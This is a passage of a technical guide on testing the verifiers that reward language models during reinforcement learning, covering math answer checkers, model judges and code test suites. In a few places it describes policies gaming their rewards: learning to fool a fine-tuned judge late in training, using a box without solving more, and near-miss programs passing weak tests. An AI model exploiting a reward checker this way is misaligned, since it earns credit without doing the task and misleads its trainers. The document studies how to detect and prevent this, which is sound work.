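The developer should decide the expected verdicts for the last four rows before running the test, so that the verifier's behaviour doesn't influence them. These verdicts are easy to get wrong. Xin counts unreduced fractions among the mathematically identical rewrites but elsewhere in the paper calls them "mathematical non-equivalences". Approximations are also difficult, because whether 1 + 3.14 counts as equal to 1 + π, an example from *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026), depends on the question and the marking criterion.

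A program can produce most of this table for thousands of references, but each rewrite needs a condition for when it applies. Writing 3/4 as a decimal is exact, but 2/3 has no exact finite decimal, so 0.667 belongs with the forms whose acceptance depends on the instructions. Removing trailing zeros is safe for 2.50 but turns 100 into 1, and a rule without a condition would record the verifier's correct rejection of 1 as a definite error.

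### Rewrites made by language models

Rules can rewrite notation well but can't easily turn "any odd number of participants" into "odd". Language differences were the most common cause of false negatives in the *TinyV* audit, so a test limited to rule-based rewrites would miss many of the false negatives that occur on real outputs. Language models can write these variants, but someone then has to check that the meaning is unchanged.

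Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, did this for mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. Language models wrote five equivalent answers for each of 500 questions per field, and five models screened out the clearly invalid ones. Human experts then labelled the cases on which the models disagreed most. The final test set has 500 items per field, of which 150 are rewritten answers and the rest are ordinary model outputs. GPT-5 was 82.6% accurate on the mathematics items overall but below 50% on the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics. If the figure for rewritten answers covers all 150 such items in mathematics, GPT-5 was right on more than 96% of the ordinary ones. The team chose items that models found hard, so the result shows that strong judges can fail on equivalent answers, but not how often.

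In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) check separately for three ways a rewriting model can fail. They first ask whether the planned change suits what the judge is meant to measure. For example, a change of formatting should not affect a judge of factual faithfulness, but it may properly affect a judge of professional style. They then ask whether the new text makes the planned change, and whether the expected effect on the score holds for that text. A test case counts only if it passes all three checks. *MAWILE* (2026), another tool for testing judges, similarly requires each type of change to have a stated scope and expected effect on the verdict.

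Ludwick and Hsiao also tested whether such results agree with human labels. They ranked 11 judge models by their scores on automatically generated tests of faithfulness, then compared that ranking with the models' ranking on FaithBench, a human-labelled benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.852, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Tests from an older tool with a fixed list of changes gave only 0.100. These results are encouraging for label-free testing, although they cover one task and few models. They also suggest that the choice of rewrites matters a great deal.

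The older tool, from *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation to a response without changing the words, among other changes. On two of the three benchmarks that included these layout tests, judges had their lowest average scores on them, below their scores on paraphrases. Each test used only ten responses, so one changed verdict moves a judge's score by ten points.

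Model judges can also give different verdicts on the same text. Dev and colleagues therefore include a test that submits identical copies of a response. Developers should run this test before the others, because a judge whose verdict changes on 5% of identical copies will appear sensitive to format even if layout has no effect on it.

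## How can format be forgiven without accepting wrong answers?

A developer can make a checker more tolerant in many ways, from rewording the prompt, which takes little effort, to having a second model review the checker's rejections. Each makes the checker accept some answers it would have rejected, and some of those may be wrong. So after every change, the developer should rescore the labelled outputs, including the incorrect ones, and read those whose verdict changed.

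Suppose a new rule raises the true-positive rate by 5 points and the false-positive rate by 1 point, so Youden's J rises by 0.04. If the policy solves half its problems, the rule accepts 25 more correct outputs and 5 more wrong ones per 1,000. But if the policy solves only one problem in ten, the rule accepts 5 more correct outputs and 9 more wrong ones, so most of the outputs it newly rewards are wrong.

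### The prompt and the extraction step

The easiest remedy is to specify in the prompt where the policy should put its answer and, when it matters, which unit or how many digits to use. Hugging Face recommends asking for a boxed answer and setting math-verify to check the box first. The safest format is one the model already uses, since the Qwen3 models kept boxing their answers even when prompted for an "Answer:" line.

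If there is no box, math-verify uses a list of search patterns, ordered from the most specific to the most general. When a pattern matches several times, math-verify tries the last match first and keeps the first one it successfully converts into a SymPy object.

This method finds many answers in unexpected places, but if the program can't read the final answer, it may grade an earlier expression instead. An output that reached the right value and then replaced it with an unreadable wrong one could therefore pass. Outputs like this belong in the test set, as do outputs that box two different answers.

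### Normalisation and comparison

Math-verify then cleans up the extracted text and parses it. It can read 10 cm as 10, 10% as 0.1 and the broken LaTeX `frac13` as 1/3. It compares the result with the reference in several ways, starting with the simplest:

1. It compares the cleaned strings.
2. It compares the structure of the expressions, so that a + b matches b + a.
3. It compares numerical values to a set precision.
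4. It subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero.

It compares finite sets element by element, intervals by their endpoints and matrices entry by entry.

Each of these allowances can be tested with a wrong answer that it might let through. For example, if the program drops the units from both the model's answer and the reference answer, it will accept 10 m when the correct answer is 10 cm.

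Hugging Face recommends stricter settings for rewards than for ordinary evaluation. These settings still do basic LaTeX clean-up and handle units, but they don't repair broken commands such as `frac13`, split equations or apply certain minor formatting fixes. Hugging Face's reason is that a policy in training should learn to write "a fully valid LaTeX answer". The disabled fixes probably include those for stray spaces and full stops, so a developer who follows this advice should rerun the punctuation tests.

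The verdict can also depend on which packages are installed. The reward code for the MATH dataset in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library uses math-verify if it is installed and otherwise compares strings after stripping whitespace. The same training script could therefore accept 0.5 for 1/2 on one machine and reject it on another.

### One-sided comparisons

Math-verify is designed to treat some pairs of answers differently depending on which one is the reference. For example, it rejects an inequality when the reference is an interval. The setting `allow_set_relation_comp` removes this restriction, but it is safe only for questions that don't already contain the inequality.

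The program also treats chains of working differently in answers and references. If the reference is 101, it accepts the answer a + 2z = 2z + a = 101, but if the reference is the whole chain, it rejects a plain 101. Hugging Face explains that a program can't easily tell an equation from a chain of working, so math-verify uses the reference to determine which form the answer should take. This approach assumes that someone has already cleaned up the references. If a dataset contains chains, shortening them to their final values is better than loosening the checker.

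### Tolerances for each kind of answer

A numerical tolerance usually needs an absolute part a and a relative part r. The checker accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| ≤ max(a, r × |reference|)

The relative part of the tolerance grows with the reference. This suits measurements but not counts, and it is why the cascade in Xin's audit accepted 10,001 for 10,000. The absolute part matters when the reference is 0, because a relative tolerance alone would then allow no error, and the checker would reject 0.0000001, a typical rounding error.

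No single pair of values suits every answer. The next table lists a suggested rule for each common type of answer, along with a wrong answer that the rule should still reject.

| Type of answer | Suggested comparison | Reference | Wrong answer to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count or other integer | exact equality | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| Exact fraction or root | symbolic equality | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Rounded measurement | within half a unit of the last digit | 3.5 | 3.6 |
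| Percentage | divide by 100 only if there is a percent sign | 0.5 | 50 |
| Interval | endpoints and type of bracket | [0, 1) | [0, 1] |
| Set of solutions | same elements in any order | {1, 4} | {1} |

The reference answer alone may not show the type, since 3 can be a count or a rounded length. Storing the type with each question avoids guessing.

### A model that reviews rejections

Rules can't anticipate every phrasing, so many developers add a language model as a judge. They usually consult it only when the rules reject an answer, because few of the answers the rules accept need correcting. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a strict symbolic checker with a small judge, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 400 outputs. The judge never rejected an output that the checker had accepted. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.5, did so once in 997 outputs.

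Most of the stronger judge's disagreements with the checker involved correct answers that the checker couldn't parse. The checker was wrong on about 8.7% of the outputs it graded, but on only 0.7% of those for AIME problems, which have integer answers. But the small judge also accepted unfinished work, so using it as a reward could encourage long partial solutions.

The judge needs instructions about what counts as equivalent. The prompt in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) allows differences in notation and order but not missing or extra solutions. It also states that an automated checker marked the answer incorrect, then has the judge decide whether the answer is "nevertheless" equivalent. That wording might sway the judge. A developer could check by removing it and comparing the verdicts.

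*Beyond Scalars* (2026) describes the same arrangement with Llama-3-70B as the judge. People checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with over 95%. The sample contains only outputs that reached the judge, so easy cases settled by the rules don't inflate the figure. But with 100 outputs, the true agreement could be as low as about 89%, and the figure doesn't show how many errors were false positives.

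### The hybrid verifier

Huang and colleagues tested this design more thoroughly. Their hybrid verifier runs math-verify first and sends the outputs it rejects to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The first three rows of the table give precision and recall in per cent on four mathematics datasets. The last row covers only outputs that math-verify had rejected and gives the share of those the small model accepted that were correct.

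| | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-verify alone | 99.9 / 95.1 | 99.5 / 93.5 | 99.7 / 95.3 | 98.8 / 87.7 |
| Model alone | 99.1 / 78.0 | 97.9 / 77.4 | 98.2 / 76.9 | 94.8 / 72.1 |
| Hybrid | 99.2 / 97.6 | 98.6 / 96.8 | 98.9 / 97.9 | 95.4 / 90.3 |
| Correct share of the model's acceptances | 76 | 70 | 75 | 52 |

The hybrid raised average recall by about 3 points. The model alone did much worse than the rules because small models can overthink simple cases. Huang and colleagues write that the hybrid's precision stayed above 98%, but they also report 95.4% on Skywork-OR1.

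Even the 95.4% figure overstates the model's contribution, because most acceptances come from the rules. On Skywork-OR1, only about half of the outputs that the rules rejected and the model then accepted were correct. The share was much higher, at 86%, for general-verifier, a model trained to check answers. A developer testing a two-stage verifier should therefore measure the second stage separately, on the outputs that the rules reject.

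Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems. The average score on six benchmarks, taken at the best point of each run, was 55.1 with math-verify alone and 58.3 with the hybrid. About two-thirds of this gain came from two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The 7.5-point gain on AMC equals three problems out of 40.

The gain also depended on how the benchmarks were graded. With GPT-4o as the grader instead of rules, the hybrid-trained policy's average was only 2 points higher (60.4 against 58.4). On one benchmark, Minerva Math, it was 3.7 points ahead under the rules but 3.3 points behind under GPT-4o. The hybrid probably helped, but we can't tell by how much from one run per verifier. A fine-tuned version of the hybrid's judge scored better on the labelled outputs but failed late in training, when the policy learned to fool it.

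### TinyV

Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to review only the answers that the rule-based Prime Verifier rejects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with incorrect ones. Some examples came from their audit of rejected outputs, and others were variants written by a larger model. TinyV receives the question, the reference and the extracted answer, and outputs only "True" or "False".

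The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with each reward, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65 | 32.40 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 |

Nearly all the gain comes from HardVerify-Math. Xu and colleagues built this benchmark from 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct answer. The average over the other three benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points, or 1.6 points when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead. Prime Verifier graded those three, so it may have missed some improvement. Still, the results suggest that TinyV helps mainly with answers that are hard to check with rules.

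TinyV added only 6% to the time of each training step. A version that reasoned before answering gave similar results, but training with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

Xu and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for TinyV, so it is unclear how many wrong answers it accepts. After their audit, about 139,000 rejected outputs still appeared to be wrong. Even at a false-positive rate of 5%, TinyV would reward about 7,000 of them.

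### A judge instead of rules

In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) propose replacing rule-based symbolic comparison with a model judge, because they consider the rules too rigid for the variety of mathematical notation. This is most attractive for answers in words, where rules do worst. However, the judge must then read every output, including the easy ones that rules can grade quickly and almost without error.

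Removing the rules also gives the policy more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes. Some model judges accept answers with no content, such as a lone bracket. A simple rule that rejects such answers before they reach the judge is worth having in either design.

### A score that ranks within the rule's verdict

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) present HERO, a method that combines rules with a learned reward model but doesn't let the model overrule the rules' decisions. They first tested both kinds of verifier on 750 outputs for HardVerify-Math questions. Math-verify, as packaged in the VERL training framework, accepted 68.4% of the correct outputs and none of the incorrect ones. The same library accepted only 38.6% of the correct outputs when called directly.

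At a low threshold, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 91.7% of the correct outputs and 46.4% of the incorrect ones. A high threshold reduced these rates to 62.4% and 18.1%.

HERO lets the rule decide which range an output's reward falls in and uses the reward model's score s to place it within that range:

- If the rule rejects the output, the reward is −α + 2α × (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min).
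- If the rule accepts the output, the reward is 1 − β + 2β × (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min).

s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among the group's outputs that share a verdict. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. For problems that are easy to check, Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05, so rejected outputs receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

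The next table applies this to the earlier group with the reference answer 1/2, where a string checker wrongly rejected 0.5. The reward-model scores are invented.

| Final answer | Truly correct? | Rule's verdict | Model's score | HERO reward | HERO advantage | Advantage with the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | yes | accept | 7 | 0.95 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 0.5 | yes | reject | 6 | 0.05 | −0.44 | −0.58 |
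| 2 | no | reject | 1 | −0.01 | −0.60 | −0.58 |
| 1/3 | no | reject | −2 | −0.05 | −0.69 | −0.58 |

HERO reduces the penalty on the correct answer 0.5 but doesn't remove it. It can help more when the rule rejects every output in a group, since the rule alone would then give no training signal. If the reward model ranks the correct outputs highest, training will reinforce them.

Every output in such a group may be wrong. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rewards spread over 0.1 can produce advantages as large as rewards spread over 1. The policy would then learn to write whichever wrong answers the reward model scores highest.

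In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the benefits outweighed this risk. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems whose answers rules could check. The table shows its average scores on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded.

| Reward during training | Easily checked | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
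| Math-verify alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as judge | 58.1 | 62.5 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

A plain weighted average of the rule's verdict and the model's score reached at most 58.7 on the easily checked benchmarks, about the same as the rule alone, so keeping the two ranges apart seems to matter.

Ranking the rejected outputs helped more than ranking the accepted ones. Tao and colleagues attribute this to richer feedback on different kinds of mistakes. It could also be because HERO ranked correct answers that had been rejected above incorrect ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

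### Should format affect the reward?

Developers disagree about whether format is part of the task. Some want to reward it because other programs must find and read the model's answer. A consistent format also makes checking more reliable because the answer is easier to extract. *DeepSeek-R1* used a separate format reward for putting the reasoning inside tags, and Hugging Face's stricter settings make valid LaTeX a condition of the reward itself.

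Others object that rewarding format makes the reward a less accurate measure of correctness. A policy can raise its average reward by learning to use a box without solving any more problems. If the box is compulsory, training also discourages sound reasoning whenever the policy leaves out the box. Xu and colleagues gave no separate format reward, but their verifier read only boxed answers, so a correct answer without a box earned nothing.

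The choice of reward changes the GRPO update. The next table gives the advantages for a group of four outputs under four possible rewards, each of which gives a correct answer 1 point before any bonus.

| Output | Format ignored | Bonus of 0.1 for a box | Bonus of 0.1 only if correct | Box required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | +1.00 | +1.09 | +1.09 | +1.73 |
| Correct, no box | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.90 | −0.58 |
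| Wrong, boxed | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, no box | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

A small bonus barely affects this group, but it can determine the advantages in a group where every answer is wrong. If two of four wrong outputs have a box, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if the two boxed answers had been correct. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoids reinforcing wrong ones, although format would still determine the advantages in groups where every answer is correct. Either way, the bonus no longer affects the advantages once every output has a box.

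Requiring the format rejects few correct answers if the policy nearly always follows it. If the policy omits the box in 1% of correct outputs, the requirement adds at most 1 percentage point to the false-negative rate. But compliance can be much lower, as it was in one of the Greek training runs.

Neither Hugging Face nor Xu and colleagues report training the same policy with and without a format reward, so they support their choices by argument rather than direct comparison. A developer can at least record correctness and format separately for every output, even if the reward combines them. Otherwise, a rise in reward early in training may be mistaken for better mathematics when the policy has only learned to use the box.

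## How is the test done when the reward comes from running code?

For a programming problem, the verifier is usually a test suite. Each test pairs an input with an expected output, and a program earns the reward only if it passes every test within a time limit. Developers can measure how often the suite rejects correct programs and accepts incorrect ones by running it on programs they already know to be right or wrong. Programming contests supply millions of such programs, because contest sites record a verdict for every submission.

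Since a program must pass every test, adding a test can only cause more rejections. That lowers the false-positive rate if the test is correct, but a single test with a wrong expected output makes the suite reject every correct program.

### From AlphaCode to CodeContests+

DeepMind ran into weak test suites in 2022 with AlphaCode, an early system for contest programming. Its dataset, CodeContests, began with about 12 tests per problem. The developers took 50 problems that a small version of the model had apparently solved, read one accepted program for each, and found that 62% were wrong. They then generated more tests by randomly changing existing inputs, and dropped evaluation problems that still had too few. With about 200 tests per problem, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell to 4%.

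Both figures are shares of accepted programs, so they measure precision, not the false-positive rate. The 4% is two programs out of 50, with a Wilson interval of about 1% to 13%. Reading only accepted programs also couldn't show whether the tests rejected correct ones.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, measured both false positives and false negatives. They sampled 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem, or as many as existed, which gave 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the older CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. A developer who checked only for false positives would have thought these tests excellent, but most of these problems would give no training signal with GRPO.

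Wang, Liu and colleagues give two main reasons. First, only 67.1% of the generated tests obeyed the rules of the problem. For example, a problem may ask for an order in which to do tasks that depend on one another, and state that no dependencies are circular. A random change to the input can create a circular dependency, which leaves no right answer. Second, the dataset included no way to recognise alternative answers to problems with several correct ones.

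For the new dataset, one language model writes a program that generates test inputs, and another writes a validator, which checks whether each input is legal. The new dataset has only about 25 tests per problem, compared with 101 in the old one, yet over 80% more problems had acceptable error rates. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with the new tests raised its score on a separate benchmark by 0.7 to 2.6 points, depending on difficulty. The gain may be small because the training method, *DAPO*, discards groups in which every output fails, so an unsolvable problem mostly wastes computing time.

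In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) later compared several test suites on 2,000 problems. They first removed invalid inputs and repaired the programs that judge problems with more than one correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct submissions accepted, then the percentage of incorrect ones rejected.

| Test suite | Valid inputs before removal (%) | Problems with one answer | Problems needing a special checker |
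|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4 | 99.0 / 76.3 | 84.7 / 77.7 |
| HardTests | 97.3 | 98.3 / 79.3 | 86.6 / 75.4 |
| TACO | 81.8 | 96.5 / 83.7 | 82.7 / 85.5 |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7 | 96.0 / 85.7 | 96.6 / 84.0 |
| CodeContests+ with targeted tests | 100 | 95.9 / 96.3 | 96.4 / 96.1 |

In the earlier study, over 4,000 of the old CodeContests test suites accepted at most 10% of correct submissions, so the average acceptance rate can't have been more than about 65%. In the later study, the old tests accept 99% of correct submissions on problems with one answer. This suggests that invalid inputs caused many of the earlier rejections, although the two teams also used different judging systems.

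An agent produced the targeted tests in the last row. It reads an incorrect program that the suite has accepted and searches for a legal input that makes the program fail. These tests raise the rejection rate by more than 10 points. The rejection rate on new incorrect programs is probably lower, because the agent designed the tests to catch programs that the old tests had accepted.

### Perfect separation and faulty labels

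*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of 456 problems from leading contests, sets the strictest standard. Its test suites were checked against a collection of more than 30,000 programs, and they accept every correct one and reject every incorrect one. To achieve this, 67 experienced contestants wrote tests aimed at the incorrect programs that had passed the automatically generated tests.

The perfect score is therefore a result on the development set. Each problem has at least 20 incorrect programs. Even if those were a fresh random sample and the tests rejected all 20, the false-positive rate on that problem could still be as high as 14%. With only 5 correct programs, the false-negative rate could be as high as 45%. The developers recognised that small collections are weak evidence, so a second team of contest veterans reviewed every test suite by hand.

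The labels can be wrong too, since "correct" usually means only that a submission passed the contest's official tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write tests for 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder. Each agent saw the problem and one correct solution, but not the official tests or the submissions being checked. Tests written by OpenAI's Codex exposed 589 faulty programs among 20,375 that the official tests had accepted. Five agents together found 906.

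A new test that contradicts an official verdict may itself be wrong, so the team checked every finding. Eight accepted programs had to produce the same expected output, and a validator had to confirm that the input was legal. Codex's tests first produced 729 repeatable failures. The team withdrew 125 because a larger sample of accepted programs supported the failed program's output, and another 15 because the outputs differed only by rounding. Nearly one in five of the original failures was therefore false, and 123 of the false ones came from a single problem.

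The official tests were still slightly better overall. When rerun on 26,682 programs they had originally rejected, they caught 93.6%, while the agents' tests caught 92% to 93% and the same number of random inputs caught about 83%. The official tests fall short of 100% because these figures don't count a program as caught if it was only too slow. The comparison favours the official tests because they had already rejected every program in it.

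Faulty labels limit how well any suite can score. The 589 programs are 2.9% of the accepted submissions and the 906 are 4.4%. If contest data in general contain that many faulty programs labelled correct, a perfect suite would appear to reject 3% to 4% of correct programs. The suites with 96% acceptance rates in the table could therefore be nearly perfect, or they could be rejecting some programs that really are correct. Shi and colleagues interpret a slightly lower acceptance rate as a sign of rigour, which is justified only if someone confirms that the newly rejected programs are faulty.

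### Why the incorrect programs must be hard

Suppose a problem asks for the largest number in a list. The next table shows how four wrong programs do on three tests, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

| Wrong program | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | −5, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prints the first number | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prints the last number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts from 0 and keeps any larger number | 0 | 0 | 1 |

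The last program is a near miss, because it works on every list that contains a positive number. A suite with only the first two tests accepts it. If 97 of 100 wrong submissions make one of the other three mistakes, that suite rejects those 97 and looks almost perfect. But a policy that has learned to avoid the crude mistakes will write mostly near misses, and the suite will reward them. The false-positive rate can therefore rise during training even if the tests stay the same.

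Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, treat such a table as a binary matrix and use it to choose wrong programs. Rows are independent if none is a combination of the others, and the rank of the matrix is the largest number of independent rows it contains. Here the rank is 3, because adding the second and third rows gives the first. The method keeps that many independent rows and picks the ones whose failures overlap least. The overlap of two programs is the number of tests both fail divided by the number that at least one fails. In this example, the method drops the program that always prints 0. The suite with two tests then rejects two of the three remaining programs, or 67%, instead of 97%.

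The rank also limits how many tests are needed. Three independent columns are enough to tell apart all the failure patterns in the matrix. They also reject every program in it, because a program that passed all three would pass every other test too. A reward function only has to reject wrong programs, and the first and third tests are enough for that here.

Luo and colleagues applied this to hundreds of thousands of wrong submissions. They first removed programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, since almost any test suite catches those. The final set has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems. On a sample of 100 problems, tests from one common generation method rejected nearly 100% of all the wrong programs but just over 50% of the selected ones. A random sample of 20 wrong programs per problem gave almost the same inflated scores as the full collection, so using fewer programs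 doesn't help unless they are chosen for variety.

Like percentages from other sets of difficult cases, these don't estimate error rates in training. The selection also can't include mistakes that the official tests never catch, because a program with such a mistake has a row of zeros.

Most of these programs were written by human contestants, whose mistakes may differ from a policy's. Xie and colleagues also tested suites on 596 programs that language models wrote for 41 recent problems. All 596 had passed the public example tests, but 63 were found to be faulty. With up to 50 inputs per problem, tests made by the *CodeContests+* method caught 81% of the 63, and tests made by an agent caught 95%. Both percentages overstate the share of all faulty programs that the tests catch, because the 63 include only those that at least one of the compared suites exposed.

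### Making programs and inputs

When few real submissions exist, developers can create incorrect programs by making small changes to a correct one. Software engineers call the results mutants. In a program that finds the largest number in a list, a typical mutation is to start the search from 0 instead of the first number. But some mutants are still correct. If the program also replaces its current best with an equal number, the result doesn't change, so the test suite should accept it.

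*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses both equivalent and non-equivalent mutants to check test suites for real software projects. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the original. The tests are too strict if they reject an equivalent mutant and too weak if they accept a non-equivalent one. The vote can be wrong, so a sample of the labels needs human review.

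Generated inputs also need to be checked. For *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) keep an input only if two correct programs give the same output for it. This removes many bad inputs without a separate validator, but two programs can also give the same output for an input that breaks the problem's rules. AlphaCode's developers required 30 correct programs to give the same output, and a third of the resulting tests still broke the rules. In the AtCoder audit, three reference programs would have been enough to confirm all 589 findings, while one would have confirmed only 92.5%.

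Luo and colleagues found that slow correct programs timed out on large but valid inputs, so the filter discarded some of the most demanding tests. They therefore used eight of the fastest correct programs for each problem.

Shi and colleagues test whether the testing tools accept anything they should reject or reject anything they should accept. Their agent tries to get an illegal input past the validator, then tries legal but unusual inputs, such as a list with one element. It also gives the checker, the program that judges outputs, wrong answers that look right and right answers that differ from the stored one. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of problems, mostly those where checking an answer is computationally hard.

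### The counterpart of format errors

A test suite that compares a program's output with a stored answer can reject a correct program for much the same reasons that a grader can reject a correct mathematical answer. Each fix again needs to be tested on an incorrect program to check that the suite still rejects it.

| Cause | Correct program at risk | Usual remedy | What the remedy might let through |
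|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | prints a space after the last number | ignore spacing | a picture made of characters with its columns out of line |
| Several valid answers | prints the order 2, 1, 3 when the stored answer is 1, 2, 3 | a checker that tests the answer against the problem | an order that leaves out a task |
| Floating-point rounding | prints 0.33333333 instead of 0.33333334 | a numerical tolerance | 10,001 for 10,000, if the tolerance also covers whole numbers |
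| Time limit | uses a sound method in a slow language or on a busy machine | a longer limit | a method too slow for the largest inputs |

About a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have several valid answers, according to Fu and colleagues. Storing every answer is rarely possible, since a problem that asks for an ordering of n tasks can have up to n! valid answers. A language model can write a checker, a program that tests whether an answer is valid, but not reliably. On 700 such problems, Fu and colleagues counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 test cases. Only 334 checkers met this threshold at first, and 426 did after a second model reviewed and corrected them.

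Time limits make it unclear whether a program that gives right answers too slowly should count as correct. AlphaCode's developers read 50 accepted programs from their improved dataset and found that 42% gave right answers but used methods too slow for the problem. Xie and colleagues left time-limit verdicts out of their audit because they couldn't recover what the problem setters had intended.

The verdict can also depend on the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the program runs. When Fu and colleagues replaced a common sandbox with their own, the number of problems passed rose from 6,851 to 7,058 out of 8,234. A useful check before training is to run known correct programs in the training sandbox, with as many simultaneous processes as training will use. Any that fail there but pass on an idle machine are false negatives caused by the load.

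### The paired control

Software projects and agent tasks rarely come with hundreds of labelled submissions. They usually have one reference solution and one starting state, such as a repository with a bug. The minimum test is a paired control, in which the reference solution must pass and the unchanged repository must fail. Checking that the unchanged repository fails is like checking that an empty answer fails in mathematics.

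*GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work on games, also requires the unfinished project to fail because the behaviour its developers removed is missing, not because of a broken installation. For agents that operate office software, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) runs the verifier before the agent acts to make sure the task isn't already complete. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the reference solution may use only the tools available to the agent, so it also shows that the task is possible with those tools.

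These controls test only one correct output and one obviously incorrect one, not near misses. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains agents to use computers, also generates counterfactual states that resemble success but should fall short of it. The verifier must score the initial state 0, the successful state 1, and every counterfactual state below 1. If the verifier fails, a model rewrites it and the system tests the new version on newly generated states, so it can't pass just by fitting the old ones. After two failed repairs, the system discards the task.

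### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, includes the paired control. Each task is a real problem report from an open-source Python project, and the tests come from the change that the project's programmers made to fix it. Some tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and they check that a change breaks nothing else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warned that many of the tests were too specific and could reject correct solutions. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

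That review missed many faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description of 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required details of implementation that the description didn't call for.
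- In 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct solution that uses another name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another task, the programmers fixed three problems at once, but the description covers only one, so a model that solves only that problem fails the tests for the other two.

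The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them. If every other task were sound, 16.4% of the whole benchmark would be flawed. The higher figure is still a concern for a developer who trains on such hard tasks, because correct solutions to the flawed ones would often get no reward.

All of these tasks had passed the paired control, because each reference solution uses the names and includes the features that its tests require. Reading the error message would have helped with `get_annotation`, since the unchanged repository fails because that name is missing, not because of the reported bug. A more general remedy is to have someone solve the task from the description alone and run the tests on that solution.

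OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken, again often because the tests are too strict or the description omits a requirement. Incorrect patches (proposed code changes) can also pass many such test suites. Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 19.8% of the leading agents' patches that had passed the original ones.

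### Many patches for one task

With many patches for each task, researchers can test a repository's test suite as thoroughly as a contest suite. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches, mostly written by coding agents, for 619 tasks. They then had other agents write tests for each task and ran those tests on all the patches.

| Agent's model | Passes the paired control (% of tasks) | Correct patches accepted (%) | Incorrect patches rejected (%) | No errors on a task (% of tasks) |
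|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3 | 50.2 | 88.6 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1 | 62.2 | 83.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 85.9 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 80.2 | 6.0 |

The best agent's tests passed the paired control and classified every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks. This measure is very strict because a task has about 133 patches on average. A test suite that classified each patch with 99% accuracy, with independent errors, would classify all 133 correctly only about a quarter of the time.

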